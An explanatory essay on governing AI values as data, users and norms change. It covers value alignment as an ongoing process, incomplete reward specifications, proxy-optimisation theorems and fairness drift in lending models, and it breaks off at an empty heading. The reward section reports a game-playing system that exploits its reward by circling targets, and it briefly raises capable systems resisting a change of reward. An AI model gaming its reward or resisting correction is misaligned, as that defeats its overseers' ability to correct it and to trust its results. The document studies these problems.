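# Governing the values of AI systems whose data, actors and motives keep changing

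## What it means for an AI system to have values

Governing AI values means getting AI systems to respect things that people consider good or worth protecting, such as fairness, privacy and safety, and making sure that they still do so years after release. Computer scientists usually call this problem value alignment. Developers have to translate a value such as fairness into a requirement, a metric, an objective or a written rule, and the result is called a value specification. A specification that worked well at launch can fail later because the data have changed, because other organisations now run the system or want something different from it, or because people have come to understand the value differently. All of this assumes some idea of what it could mean for a machine to have a value.

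### The parts of an AI system

When a bank screens loan applications with a machine-learning model, whether applicants are treated fairly depends on the model, the officers who read its scores, lending law and the bank's own rules about refusals. This is a sociotechnical system, in which technical devices, people and institutional rules jointly determine the result. The term comes from Eric Trist, Ken Bamforth and Fred Emery of the Tavistock Institute in London, who studied work in English coal mines in the mid-twentieth century.

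In 2020 the philosopher Ibo van de Poel extended the idea to AI. He argued that traditional sociotechnical systems consist of artifacts, human agents and institutions, and that AI adds artificial agents and technical norms.

| Building block | In the bank's system | Can it embody a value? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical artifacts | The application website and the database | Yes |
| Human agents | Applicants, loan officers, engineers | No; people hold values and can build them into other things |
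| Institutions | Lending law; a rule that an officer reviews every refusal | Yes |
| Artificial agents | The model, if it goes on learning from repayments | Yes, and it can lose the value again |
| Technical norms | Code that stops the model from refusing anyone without passing the case to an officer | Yes |

An artificial agent, in van de Poel's sense, acts with some autonomy, interacts with its surroundings and adapts to them. It has no intentions, and he declines to call it a moral agent. Technical norms do for artificial agents what institutions do for people, with one difference that matters for control. A person can break a rule and pay the price, whereas a designer can in principle write a norm that the software always obeys. (Designers often prefer norms with exceptions, since following the law takes some interpretation.)

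### Intended, embodied and realised values

Expert bodies, including the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI, had by then published lists of principles for AI to respect. Van de Poel asked how anyone could check whether a particular system respects them. The designers' intentions are not enough, because good intentions can still lead to a bad product. Evidence from use arrives late, and some of it has little to do with the design. For example, a single fatal crash does not show that a self-driving car is unsafe, since the cause may be a freak event or irregular use. He therefore proposed a third notion, the embodied value, which sits between what designers intend and what happens in use.

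An artifact embodies a value if it has the potential to achieve or contribute to that value under appropriate circumstances, and has this potential because its designers built it for that value. A sea dike meets both conditions because engineers built it to protect people from floods, and it does. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody that disvalue because nobody designed it for killing. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody the value of patient well-being if it fails to serve that value, even though its makers meant it to. The realised value is what using the artifact brings about, which can differ from the embodied value when people use the artifact in ways its designers did not expect.

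The test is hardest to apply to harm that nobody intended but that keeps happening. Van de Poel's example is a recommender system, software that selects what a user sees next, whose makers want to serve their customers but which steadily contributes to echo chambers. By the test it does not embody untruth, because nobody designed it for untruth, and many readers will find this odd. Dropping the reference to intentions, an option he associates with the philosopher Michael Klenk, would fix this case. But then the bread knife would embody killing, and practically every object would embody every misuse of it. Van de Poel keeps the intentions and relies on a duty to redesign. Once a harm occurs systematically, the designers are obliged to design against it, and a recommender that they leave alone fails to embody the positive value it ought to have. This saves the definition, but a user stuck in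 an echo chamber gains little from hearing that the system merely lacks truthfulness. For governance, both readings require much the same thing, which is that someone watch the system closely enough to notice the pattern of harm.

A further difficulty is that hardly anyone designs an AI system as a whole, because these systems grow out of older ones. Van de Poel therefore relaxes the first condition, so that a system embodies a value if the components somebody designed for that value make the system conducive to it. The bank's system could then embody fairness because of a good review rule, even if the model itself does not, and the bank could add a value by changing one component. Van de Poel thinks institutions are often the best component to change, because they govern how people deal with one another and with the machines. For the artificial agents, he would focus on the technical norms,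 which he thinks researchers had neglected in favour of building ethics into the agents themselves.

Artificial agents can also lose values. In van de Poel's term, an agent "disembodies" a value when it adapts and, as a result, no longer promotes that value under normal circumstances. Suppose the bank's engineers built the model to treat equally creditworthy applicants from two districts alike, and at launch it did. The model keeps learning from each month's repayments, and a year later it refuses such applicants from one district more often than from the other, although nobody at the bank decided that it should.

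The definition of disembodiment covers only changes in the agent. A model that its developer freezes at release does not adapt, so it cannot disembody a value. But the applicants, the economy or the officers' habits can change until using the model no longer brings about fairness. The value is then no longer realised, though the model arguably still embodies it, because an embodied value only has to produce results "under appropriate circumstances". Van de Poel suggests that designers who worry about disembodiment can restrict how far an agent adapts or make some technical norms unalterable, but neither step helps when the world changes around a frozen model.

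His more general conclusion, that people have to monitor the realised values and keep redesigning, does cover both cases. He grants that this is somewhat paradoxical, since more autonomous systems would seem to need less human intervention. What to redesign depends on where the gap lies. If the design is sound but people use the system badly, they have to change how they use it. If the system never embodied the values its designers intended, they have to change the design. If it causes a harm the designers did not foresee, such as discrimination, they may have to add a value to the ones they set out to serve.

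### Value sensitive design

From Van de Poel's account, an assessor can learn what to look for. Value sensitive design, an older approach, is an attempt to give design teams a way of working. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began to develop it at the University of Washington around 1990. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life" and divide the work into three kinds of investigation. In conceptual investigations, designers identify the people a product affects, including those who never use it, and work out which values are at stake and what those values mean. In empirical investigations, they use interviews, surveys, observation and experiments to learn how people understand and rank the values. In technical investigations, they study how a technology's properties help or hinder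 a value and how to build technology that supports it.

One of their cases is the web cookie, a small file that a website stores on a visitor's computer. In the conceptual work, the researchers broke informed consent down into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then used these five criteria to review five years of the browsers Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer. Cookie controls had improved, but in 1999, as in 1995, a newly installed browser accepted all cookies without telling the user. The team then redesigned part of the Mozilla browser so that users could see cookies as they arrived and manage them immediately. Evaluations during the redesign led the team to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face constant requests for consent may stop paying attention to them.

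Critics object that the method treats values as settled too early. Le Dantec and colleagues argued that a team that arrives with a list of likely values may miss those that emerge only in the particular case. Manders-Huits criticized the definition because what people consider important may be a preference with no moral weight. Van de Poel would at least agree that people sometimes value things without good reason. Others add that a learning system can acquire values or disvalues after deployment that nobody could have foreseen during design.

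The cookie project partly answers this, since the team revised its understanding of consent halfway through, but the project did not uncover any value that the team had not started with. Friedman and colleagues call the method iterative, but the iteration is in the design process. They write of supporting "enduring human values", which suggests that the values themselves stay fixed. Steven Umbrello and van de Poel have since proposed extending the method over a system's whole life, with monitoring after release and redesign when unwanted values appear.

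### Data and the wider ecosystem

After release, an AI system receives data that its designers never saw. Engineers commonly describe large bodies of data by their volume, velocity and variety. This scheme comes from a research note of 6 February 2001 by Doug Laney, then an analyst at META Group, who republished it in *Deja VVVu* (AIIM, 2012). TechTarget's *3 V's* defines volume as the amount of data, velocity as the speed of processing and variety as the number of types. A bank with fifty million past loans on file has volume. A card company that must judge a payment while the customer waits at the till has to handle velocity. A hospital record that combines blood-test figures, X-ray images and a doctor's typed notes has variety.

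Laney's scheme was about data management and describes how hard data are to handle. Others later proposed more Vs, including "variability", which he found interesting but did not accept as part of the definition. The three Vs therefore don't cover whether this year's data still resemble last year's. Engineers call that kind of change drift, and it can undo a value even if no one changes the system. High volume and velocity make drift harder to notice, since no employee can read fifty million records or look at each payment.

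An AI "ecosystem" consists of many systems that depend on one another, with no single designer in charge of them all. In *AI Ecosystems for Human Flourishing*, Bernd Stahl (2021) uses the metaphor to argue that relations between the parts are often non-linear, so an intervention can have the opposite of its intended effect. The technical, legal and social environments around an ecosystem also change at different rates. He gives the example of liability law, which determines who pays for damage and so shapes how a society uses AI. Lawyers who know liability law do not necessarily know AI, and each field of application has its own expectations of what the rules should do.

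Stahl's most useful point for judging a system is that an ecosystem's boundary depends at least partly on who draws it, and why. One observer may look at the global AI industry, another at German hospitals. An assessor who looks only at the bank's model will ask whether its scores are fair. Including the officers, the firm that sold the bank its data and the courts that hear complaints may make the same bank look better or worse. Stahl asks people to state their boundaries and their purpose in drawing them, which may be economic efficiency, social control or human flourishing. But the metaphor gives no rule for choosing a boundary, so two honest assessors can still disagree about one system because they have looked at different things.

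### Alignment as a process

If systems, surroundings and users all keep changing, a developer can hardly align a system once and be finished. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) give the fullest survey of this view in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. They analysed the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of 172 papers, coded 85 of those in full, and used the results to define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. In one part of the process, people express their values, reconcile them with other people's and make them usable in a given context. The other part, which the review calls calibration, consists of evaluation, feedback and adjustment. The process moves back and forth between the two because calibration may reveal an overlooked value or group of people.

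AI systems' values need calibration because circumstances change, and they do so at very different speeds. The context of a decision can change in moments. A social care robot may need to act on different values with a patient, a nurse and a relative, and to switch between them as it moves from room to room. What a user wants from a system changes more slowly. Someone who came to a social media platform for entertainment may later care more about their mental health, and a recommender that keeps offering entertainment would then no longer suit them. A society's understanding of a value changes most slowly, over years, decades or even centuries, according to McKinlay and colleagues. Men once fought duels over their honour. People still understand honour as a value, but duelling would now be a crime in many countries.

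These speeds call for different responses. The robot has to recognise its context by itself because it moves between rooms too quickly for a committee to review each change. The social media operator has to reassess regularly what users want, which intrudes somewhat on their privacy and tries their patience. For the slowest changes, the reviewers recommend keeping systems replaceable, and they caution that the many legacy systems still in service show this can't be taken for granted.

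McKinlay and colleagues also found that researchers had neglected calibration, and that most evaluations relied on simulations or theoretical proofs. Only two of the studies they surveyed had people examine or interact with a system to assess its alignment. These findings should be read with caution because a single person did the coding, the search covered English-language papers up to November 2023, and the selection of 85 papers favoured implementation over governance. Audits and monitoring are largely matters of governance, so part of the apparent neglect may reflect that choice.

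Calibration outside the laboratory relies mainly on participation, audits and monitoring. Participation means that people who use a system, or are affected by it, help set, apply or revise its values. An audit is a structured examination of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, by insiders or outsiders. Monitoring is repeated measurement of a system in use, with set conditions that require someone to act. The review lists as open questions how often such checks should take place and what should follow when a check reveals misalignment.

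## Why a written specification of values is incomplete

How often people need to check an AI system depends partly on what its designers left out of the original specification. Every specification leaves something out, even if the data, the users and their values never change. Lawyers and economists have studied this problem for decades in contracts, where it is easier to see.

### Gaps in contracts and in rewards

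A grocer agrees to pay a farmer $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The contract does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. A "complete contingent contract" would settle what each side must do and receive in every possible situation, but hardly anyone can write one in practice. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares such contracts with the reward functions of AI systems. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the system learns to maximize the total. When OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game, the system learned to circle around the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

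Rewards have gaps for nearly the same reasons contracts do. Nobody can foresee every situation, and foreseeing more of them takes time and money. Parties to a contract care about some things that no court could verify, and engineers know of goals that no available training method can turn into a reward. Parties also leave gaps on purpose. If they expect to know more next year, they may do better to sign a loose agreement now and renegotiate, or to let a judge with later information settle any dispute. Similarly, an AI developer can release a system with a rough reward now or wait to understand the task better, depending on how much harm the rough reward could do in the meantime. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that wrong rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

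People manage with incomplete contracts because courts and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier safety research, in which a worker is paid a fixed sum for each box she carries across a room. When a vase stands in her path, she walks around it even though her contract does not mention vases, because otherwise she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Lawyers call an unwritten obligation like this an implied term. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes has no implied terms, so it knocks the vase over.

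A rule against breaking things would not fix the robot's behavior. The boxes may hold equipment that injured patients need at once, and then nobody would care about the vase unless the patients hold it sacred and believe that breaking it will slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that developers cannot load a community's norms into a machine, just as they cannot write a complete contract. The robot would need the ability to work out what people in each setting would condemn, and the separate ability to count that against an action. Language models, which came into wide use after the paper, can usually describe the custom about vases, but a system that can describe the custom may still not follow it when its reward favors doing otherwise. The threat of a fine or a bad reference helps keep the human worker careful, but it has no obvious effect on software.

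Changing an AI system's reward is in one respect easier than renegotiating a contract because, unlike many contract partners, an ordinary AI system does not demand payment before accepting new terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider more capable systems that might resist a change of reward. Someone still has to notice that the old reward has gone wrong before it can be changed.

The gaps do the most damage when designers strongly reward the measurable part of a job and cannot reward the rest. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991, using teaching as an example. If a school pays a teacher by her pupils' test scores, she will drill them for the test and spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may serve the school better. A garage that pays mechanics for each repair gives them a reason to make unnecessary repairs. The same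 reasoning suggests that the makers of a self-driving car may have to reward speed less than they could, because they have no reliable way to reward courtesy to other drivers.

### What happens to the values a proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this worry mathematically. In the model, a human cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The human gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. The robot then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as high as the constraint permits.

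Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above that value. Even without any hostility towards that attribute, the robot could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the resources this frees to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, so the process would not yet have settled.

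A floor may be tolerable, in which case the first theorem is no cause for alarm. The second theorem gives the conditions for disaster. For any level of utility, however low, fully optimising the proxy leaves the human at or below that level if the floor of one omitted attribute is deep enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if, for each level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is closed and bounded (a compactness condition). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough to meet this condition, given some technical assumptions. Returns diminish when another unit of an attribute adds less, relative to what it uses up, the more of that attribute people already have.

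A recommender system illustrates the model. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. They include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because these are easier to measure. True utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. It ends up below its starting point whichever pair of attributes the designers choose.

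These results describe the end of the process and do not establish when the harm begins. A weak system, or one that its operator stops early, may do more good than harm throughout, so *Consequences of Misaligned AI* also supports a case for restraint. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places that paper among works that propose limiting how hard a system optimises. The model also assumes that the attributes compete. If a designer can improve fairness and accuracy together, optimising a proxy for one need not hurt the other until these joint improvements run out.

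### Two remedies and their conditions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two solutions. One is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant. If the proxy then matches the human's preferences over the remaining attributes, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. But the robot would have to leave a large and partly unknown set of things unchanged, and a designer who could list them all would already have done much of the work of writing a complete objective.

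The other remedy is for the human to review the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. Without further assumptions this guarantees nothing, because the robot could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first review. The only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an "efficient" robot, which sacrifices an omitted attribute only as far as doing so raises the proxy. The human then builds the proxy from the attributes where another unit currently adds the most utility relative to what it uses up. With this proxy, a higher score guarantees higher utility as long as the world stays close to its current state. The human has to choose again before the robot moves the world too far from that state.

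The guarantee holds only while the robot travels a short distance between reviews, and that distance depends on its speed multiplied by the time between them. If the human combines both remedies, the process converges on the best possible state, but the robot must meet the requirements of both.

### A worked illustration

In this invented example, people care about two things, x and y, which always add up to 100. Their utility is √x + √y. The proxy measures only x, and the system starts with 50 of each and moves 10 units from y to x in each period.

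| Period | x | y | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 14.07 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 13.84 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 13.42 |
| 4 | 90 | 10 | 12.65 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

Without review, utility falls from 14.14 to 10 and stays there. Because y cannot go below zero, the example illustrates the first theorem but not the unlimited loss in the second. If reviewers switch the proxy to the neglected attribute every four periods, utility falls no lower than 12.65, and if they switch it every two periods, no lower than 13.84. A review every five periods comes too late to prevent the worst outcome.

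If the system instead moves 20 units per period, reviewing it every two periods lets utility fall to 12.65, whereas the same schedule previously kept it at 13.84 or above. Maintaining that earlier minimum now requires reviews twice as often, so a schedule that was adequate for one version of a system may be inadequate for a faster one.

The losses also start small. Utility falls by about 2 per cent over the first two periods, which a reviewer with imprecise measurements could easily miss, but it falls more in the fifth period than in the first four combined. A small loss at the first review is therefore weak evidence that reviews can be rare.

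Starting from 50 of each puts the system at a disadvantage, because that is already the best possible state and any change lowers utility. If it starts at 90 and 10 instead and the proxy counts y, utility rises from 12.65 to 14.14 in four periods. After that, utility falls only if nobody intervenes. The proxy then does harm, even though neither the data nor anyone's values have changed.

All of this assumes that reviewers can see y. In the recommender example, the designers left out community well-being because it is extremely hard to measure, so reviewers would have trouble seeing it too. A reviewer who looks only at the proxy's figures will see x rise from 50 to 100 and report steady progress.

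### LaCroix's three axes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the human sees the whole state of the world and is the only person whose utility counts. LaCroix (2026) drops both assumptions in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. He starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent, and describes misalignment along three axes.

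The objectives axis is the distance between the system's formal objective and what the principal wants. For example, predictive policing software is supposed to help reduce crime, but it learns from arrest records, which reflect where police have been active more than where crimes occur.

The information axis covers what people can observe and verify. LaCroix adapts three problems from economics that would remain even if the model's objective were perfect. The bank from the previous section could face all three if it bought its lending model from a supplier. It may not know the model's weaknesses when it signs the contract (adverse selection). Once the model is running, the bank may be unable to see how it arrives at a score (moral hazard). If a refused applicant sues, both sides may be unable to prove to a court whether the score was fair (non-verifiability).

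The principals axis concerns whose interests the system serves. LaCroix separates "shareholders", everyone who builds, runs, regulates, uses or profits from a system, from "stakeholders", the people it affects. The groups overlap, but he expects the most serious misalignment where they do not. A system can serve its developer exactly as intended and still be badly aligned for people who never agreed to it.

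Progress on one axis can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. For instance, consulting more groups makes it harder to write one objective for all of them. LaCroix concludes that alignment is fundamentally a matter of governance, and that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

This follows for the principals axis. If depositors want cautious lending and residents of a poor district want more loans, improving the model won't settle who should give way. Someone with authority has to decide, and the rest of the argument is about who that is and who can challenge the decision.

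The other two axes give less support to LaCroix's claim that governance is the primary medium of alignment. Better training methods narrow the gap between an objective and its purpose, and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings let its owner see more of them. Institutions can order and fund this work, but engineers have to do it. The three axes do establish that engineering "alone" cannot solve the problem, as LaCroix writes in places, but that does not show that engineering is secondary to governance.

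LaCroix allows that for some systems the problem is mainly technical. Based on his three axes, he proposes a "scaling hypothesis" that alignment becomes harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. He calls this a structural claim, not a theorem. His example of a comparatively easy case is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which had a narrow target and few groups with a stake in how researchers defined it. The hypothesis is plausible, but AlphaFold differs from a general chatbot in many ways, including how easily scientists can check its answers, so the example cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from disagreement among people.

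LaCroix goes too far when he argues that degrees of misalignment are impossible in principle to measure for complex objectives. He reasons that anyone who could reliably measure the gap between a proxy and the real objective could use that measure to write a better proxy. But some evidence can reveal a failure and still be far too slow or expensive to collect for training. A bank could interview two hundred refused applicants and learn that its model treats one district badly, but it couldn't repeat those interviews for every adjustment during training. If people could never detect misalignment, the audits that LaCroix recommends would also be pointless. His argument is stronger against the hope that a single score could measure alignment.

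He also argues that agreeing on a fair procedure for choosing a system's values is not enough. The procedure may settle who decides, but the objective it produces can still be a poor proxy and the system can still be opaque. This is correct, and it applies to governance in general. A regulator acts for the public under a statute that is itself an incomplete contract, and sees only part of what firms do.

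### The case for a system that keeps learning

A serious objection to repeatedly reviewing and rewriting a specification is that a developer could do without a list of values and give the system one standing instruction to find out what people want now and help them get it. The system's behavior would change when people changed their minds, without any change to the instruction. Later users would also not have to live under the values of whoever wrote the specification.

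*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) discusses the version of this idea that the computer scientist Stuart Russell put forward in 2019. In Russell's design, the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences. It starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from human behaviour. This uncertainty gives it a reason to ask what people want and to accept correction. The design might also keep a robot from breaking the vase, since a robot that watches people walk around vases has evidence that they want them whole.

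Many who would not adopt Russell's design agree that a fixed objective is a mistake. Tzeng and Dignum (2025) argue in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that systems should adapt as values evolve, for example by giving more weight to sustainability as people care more about it. Their examples also show how hard it is to track values by observing behaviour. An employee who values honesty may withhold information from a client for a few weeks because her manager told her to during a negotiation. A system that updates quickly would conclude that she no longer cares much about honesty. A system that updates slowly would avoid this error but lag behind when her values do change.

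Behaviour is only a proxy for preferences, and preferences may be a poor stand-in for values. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticises this reliance at length, notes that even defenders of using preferences acknowledge several difficulties: some preferences are antisocial, preferences change, behaviour is an unreliable guide to them, and different people's preferences have to be combined somehow. The proxy theorem also applies to a recommender that infers what its users want from their clicks, because it is optimising a partial measure, however often it updates. Learning from behaviour also means watching people, which may violate the privacy that the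 system is supposed to protect.

A defender of the learning approach can treat most of these difficulties as engineering problems. With better models of human error, the system would separate the employee's values from her manager's orders, and users could state their wishes directly instead of being watched. These replies are reasonable, but they depend on there being a right answer for the system to learn.

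### When there is no standard to learn

Dobbe and colleagues distinguish normative uncertainty, where a standard exists but the system has yet to learn it, from normative indeterminacy, where the people concerned have no prior standard or consensus for the situation. More observation reduces uncertainty but does not remove indeterminacy, because there is not yet a standard or consensus to observe.

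Dobbe and colleagues compare ways of treating values using an old puzzle about when a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time stops being a heap. Some philosophers, the epistemicists, hold that this happens at an exact number of grains, although nobody knows the number. Dobbe and colleagues think that preference learning treats values in the same way, as though enough data would reveal a precise answer. Other philosophers hold that the world contains no such boundary, or that each community draws its own. Dobbe and colleagues connect these two positions with other kinds of feedback that AI developers receive, namely outright refusal of a system and demands for equitable outcomes between groups. They do not think any one of the three is enough by itself.

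Dobbe and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. Suppose someone cannot choose between a career in law and one in music. If the two were equal for her, an extra $100 a year in the law job would settle the matter, but normally it does not. Chang calls choices between such options hard choices. Dobbe and colleagues extend the idea from one person to groups with different interests and unequal power, which makes hard choices political.

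In their account, hard choices come up throughout development. The bank first has to decide what its lending system is for and who gets a say in that decision. It involves more people to win legitimacy, but it also has to reach an agreement that it can build. Its engineers then choose what the model may take into account. If they leave out rent payments, the model may overlook reliable tenants, but including them reduces people's lives to one more payment record. Choosing what to optimise and how to test it also takes judgement, because a system can meet its written requirements and still fail the people who deal with it. Once the system is running, the bank has to decide whether applicants can opt out of the model and whether they can get it changed.

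Suppose that in the worked illustration one group still has the utility √x + √y, while a second group cares twice as much about y and has the utility √x + 2√y. The first group thinks 50 of each is best, and the second prefers 20 of x and 80 of y. Between those two points, every move that pleases one group displeases the other. Reviewers therefore can't determine where the system should stop, however often they meet and however accurately they measure x and y.

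A system that maximises the combined preferences of both groups, as advocates of preference learning would propose, still needs a way to weight them. Weighting the groups equally, by size or by need gives different results, and each choice is a judgement about fairness. The system could ask people which weighting they prefer, but it would then have to weight their answers. An instruction to give people what they want is therefore also a specification. It has to state whose wishes count, what behaviour is evidence of those wishes and how to combine them, and any of these parts can have gaps.

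The reply leaves much of the learning approach intact. Where a system serves one person, such as an assistant that learns when its user likes to hold meetings, there is usually a fact about what that person wants, and a system that keeps learning it will do better than one whose specification is rewritten yearly. The vase is mostly a case of uncertainty too, since nearly everyone in the room would agree about it if asked. Dobbe and colleagues give no test for telling the two conditions apart. A long disagreement may mean that no standard exists, or only that nobody has yet found the fact or argument that would end it, and an epistemicist can always ask for more data. This philosophical dispute matters less for governance, because a bank that has to decide on loans this month has no agreed standard to apply, whatever further research might find.

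The two conditions can also follow one another. When a contract has a gap and custom provides no answer, a judge still has to rule, and in some legal systems that ruling becomes a standard for later cases. Similarly, if the bank, its regulator and the residents settle what counts as fair lending, a system can learn that standard and apply it to cases nobody discussed. The bank then depends on people's objections to find out that they have stopped accepting the settlement, because repayment records won't show it. Dobbe and colleagues therefore count dissent as a form of feedback.

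## How changing data undermines values that held at launch

Suppose the bank, its regulator and the residents agree that lending is fair if, among applicants who would repay a loan, the bank refuses the same share in each of two districts. At launch, the bank's model meets this standard. Even if nobody's values change and the bank leaves the model alone, the bank can still break its promise later, because next year's applicants will differ from those it tested the model on.

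### Three kinds of drift

X stands for what the bank knows about an applicant, such as income, debts and years in the current job, and Y for whether that person would default. The model estimates P(Y | X), the probability of default given that information. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how robust neural networks are to changes in data over time, divides drift into covariate shift, label shift and concept drift.

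Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the mix of applications, while the risk attached to each application stays the same. Suppose the bank starts taking applications by phone, and many more people in their early twenties apply. The model saw few of them in training and may judge them badly. These errors hardly affected the totals at launch, but they do now that there are more young applicants. If most of those applicants live in one district, most of the errors will fall there.

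Label shift is a change in P(Y), the share of people who default. The usual definition adds that defaulters still look like earlier defaulters on paper, and reliable borrowers like earlier reliable borrowers, so that only the proportions move. For example, rents rise in one district, and 30 per cent of its applicants would now default instead of 20. (The assumption suits medicine better than lending, since a disease produces much the same symptoms however many people have it.)

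Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), so the same application no longer implies the same probability of an outcome. For example, staying only two years in a job may once have suggested an unsteady worker. If local employers then switch to short contracts, almost everyone will have short stays, but the model will keep rejecting applicants for them.

The three kinds of shift overlap. When the share of defaulters rises, the risk of default for a middling application normally rises too, so label shift usually also changes P(Y | X). A recession can cause all three within months. Telling them apart is still worthwhile because they damage different measures of fairness and need different fixes.

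### Volume, velocity and variety

Each of Laney's three Vs affects how long a test done at launch stays valid.

A large dataset makes averages precise, but a precise average can still hide a change that affects only a small group. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used data on 1.74 million operations on American military veterans, about ten in eleven of them on men. If a model's accuracy fell by ten percentage points for women alone, its overall accuracy would fall by less than one point. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, warns that fairness can deteriorate while overall figures look stable, and adds that most of the audit literature evaluates a model at one point in time. Dividing even a huge dataset by group and by quarter can leave too few cases for some comparisons. Davis and colleagues had too few to compare any racial groups except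 Black and White patients.

How fast data changes matters in relation to how often models are revised. In the early months of the coronavirus pandemic, hospital patients and their symptoms changed so much that one model for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, issued 43 per cent more alerts, and its operators temporarily disabled it. American mortgage lending changes more slowly, but its models barely changed. Liu (2026) points out in *Fairness Drift* that lenders had to use credit-score models from the early 2000s until a regulator approved replacements in 2022.

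Using more varied data can make a system fairer. When the property assessor of Cook County, Illinois, added flood risk, airport noise and distance to public transport to the data used to value homes, the change contributed to a gain in fairness in Chicago, according to Liu. But each added source can go out of date, and two sources may record the same kind of event differently. Police databases, for instance, combine crimes that residents reported with crimes that patrols came across. The proportions change whenever commanders move the patrols, so the results of a test on last year's records may not hold for this year's.

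### When a base rate moves

Label shift has a precise link to fairness, which emerged from a dispute about criminal justice. COMPAS is a commercial product that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that there was no contradiction. In the Florida county behind the dispute, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, and with unequal rates a score that is equally reliable for both groups must make unequal errors. This follows from an identity that holds within any group:

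FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the bank, with a refusal in place of a high-risk score, the symbols have these meanings:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of refused applicants who would in fact have defaulted.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the bank accepts.
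- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of reliable applicants whom the bank refuses.

Chouldechova used the identity to compare two groups at the same time, but it also holds when one group is compared with itself at a later date. An example is a group of 1,000 applicants from the district where rents have risen.

| | Launch, p = 0.2 | Later, p = 0.3, with PPV and FNR fixed | Later, p = 0.3, with a frozen model and pure label shift |
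|---|---|---|---|
| Would default | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Defaulters refused | 140 | 210 | 210 |
| Would repay | 800 | 700 | 700 |
| Reliable applicants refused | 93 | 140 | 82 |
| FPR | 11.7% | 20% | 11.7% |
| FNR | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| PPV | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| Share of all applicants refused | 23.3% | 35% | 29.2% |

If the positive predictive value stays at 0.6 and the false negative rate at 0.3, a rise in the base rate from 0.2 to 0.3 in the district with rising rents increases its false positive rate from 11.7 to 20 per cent. If the other district's base rate stays at 0.2, a reliable applicant from the district with rising rents is about 1.7 times as likely to be refused as a reliable applicant from the other.

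The assumption that PPV and FNR stay fixed, however, does not hold for a frozen model under pure label shift. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that both error rates of such a model stay the same, as in the last column, so the bank would keep its promise to reliable applicants. A bank that had promised equal refusal rates would break its promise, since it now refuses 29.2 per cent of one district and 23.3 per cent of the other. Asiaee and Aryan also prove that hardly any model can avoid this. Refusal rates can be equal both before and after a shift only if the model cannot tell defaulters from reliable applicants, or if the changes in the two base rates happen to be in one exact ratio.

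The bank could still cause the higher error rate itself if it has to show that a refusal is equally reliable in both districts. To bring PPV back down from 0.72 to 0.6, it would have to refuse people at a lower level of risk, which would catch more defaulters but push the false positive rate above 20 per cent. The case in the middle column, where FNR is also unchanged, arises only if the model has also become worse at telling applicants who will default from those who will repay. Whether a rising base rate makes lending less fair therefore depends on what the bank promised to keep equal and how it reacts. The identity cannot be used to decide which promise was right, and Chouldechova treats fairness as an ethical matter that statistics cannot define.

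### Models that change what they predict

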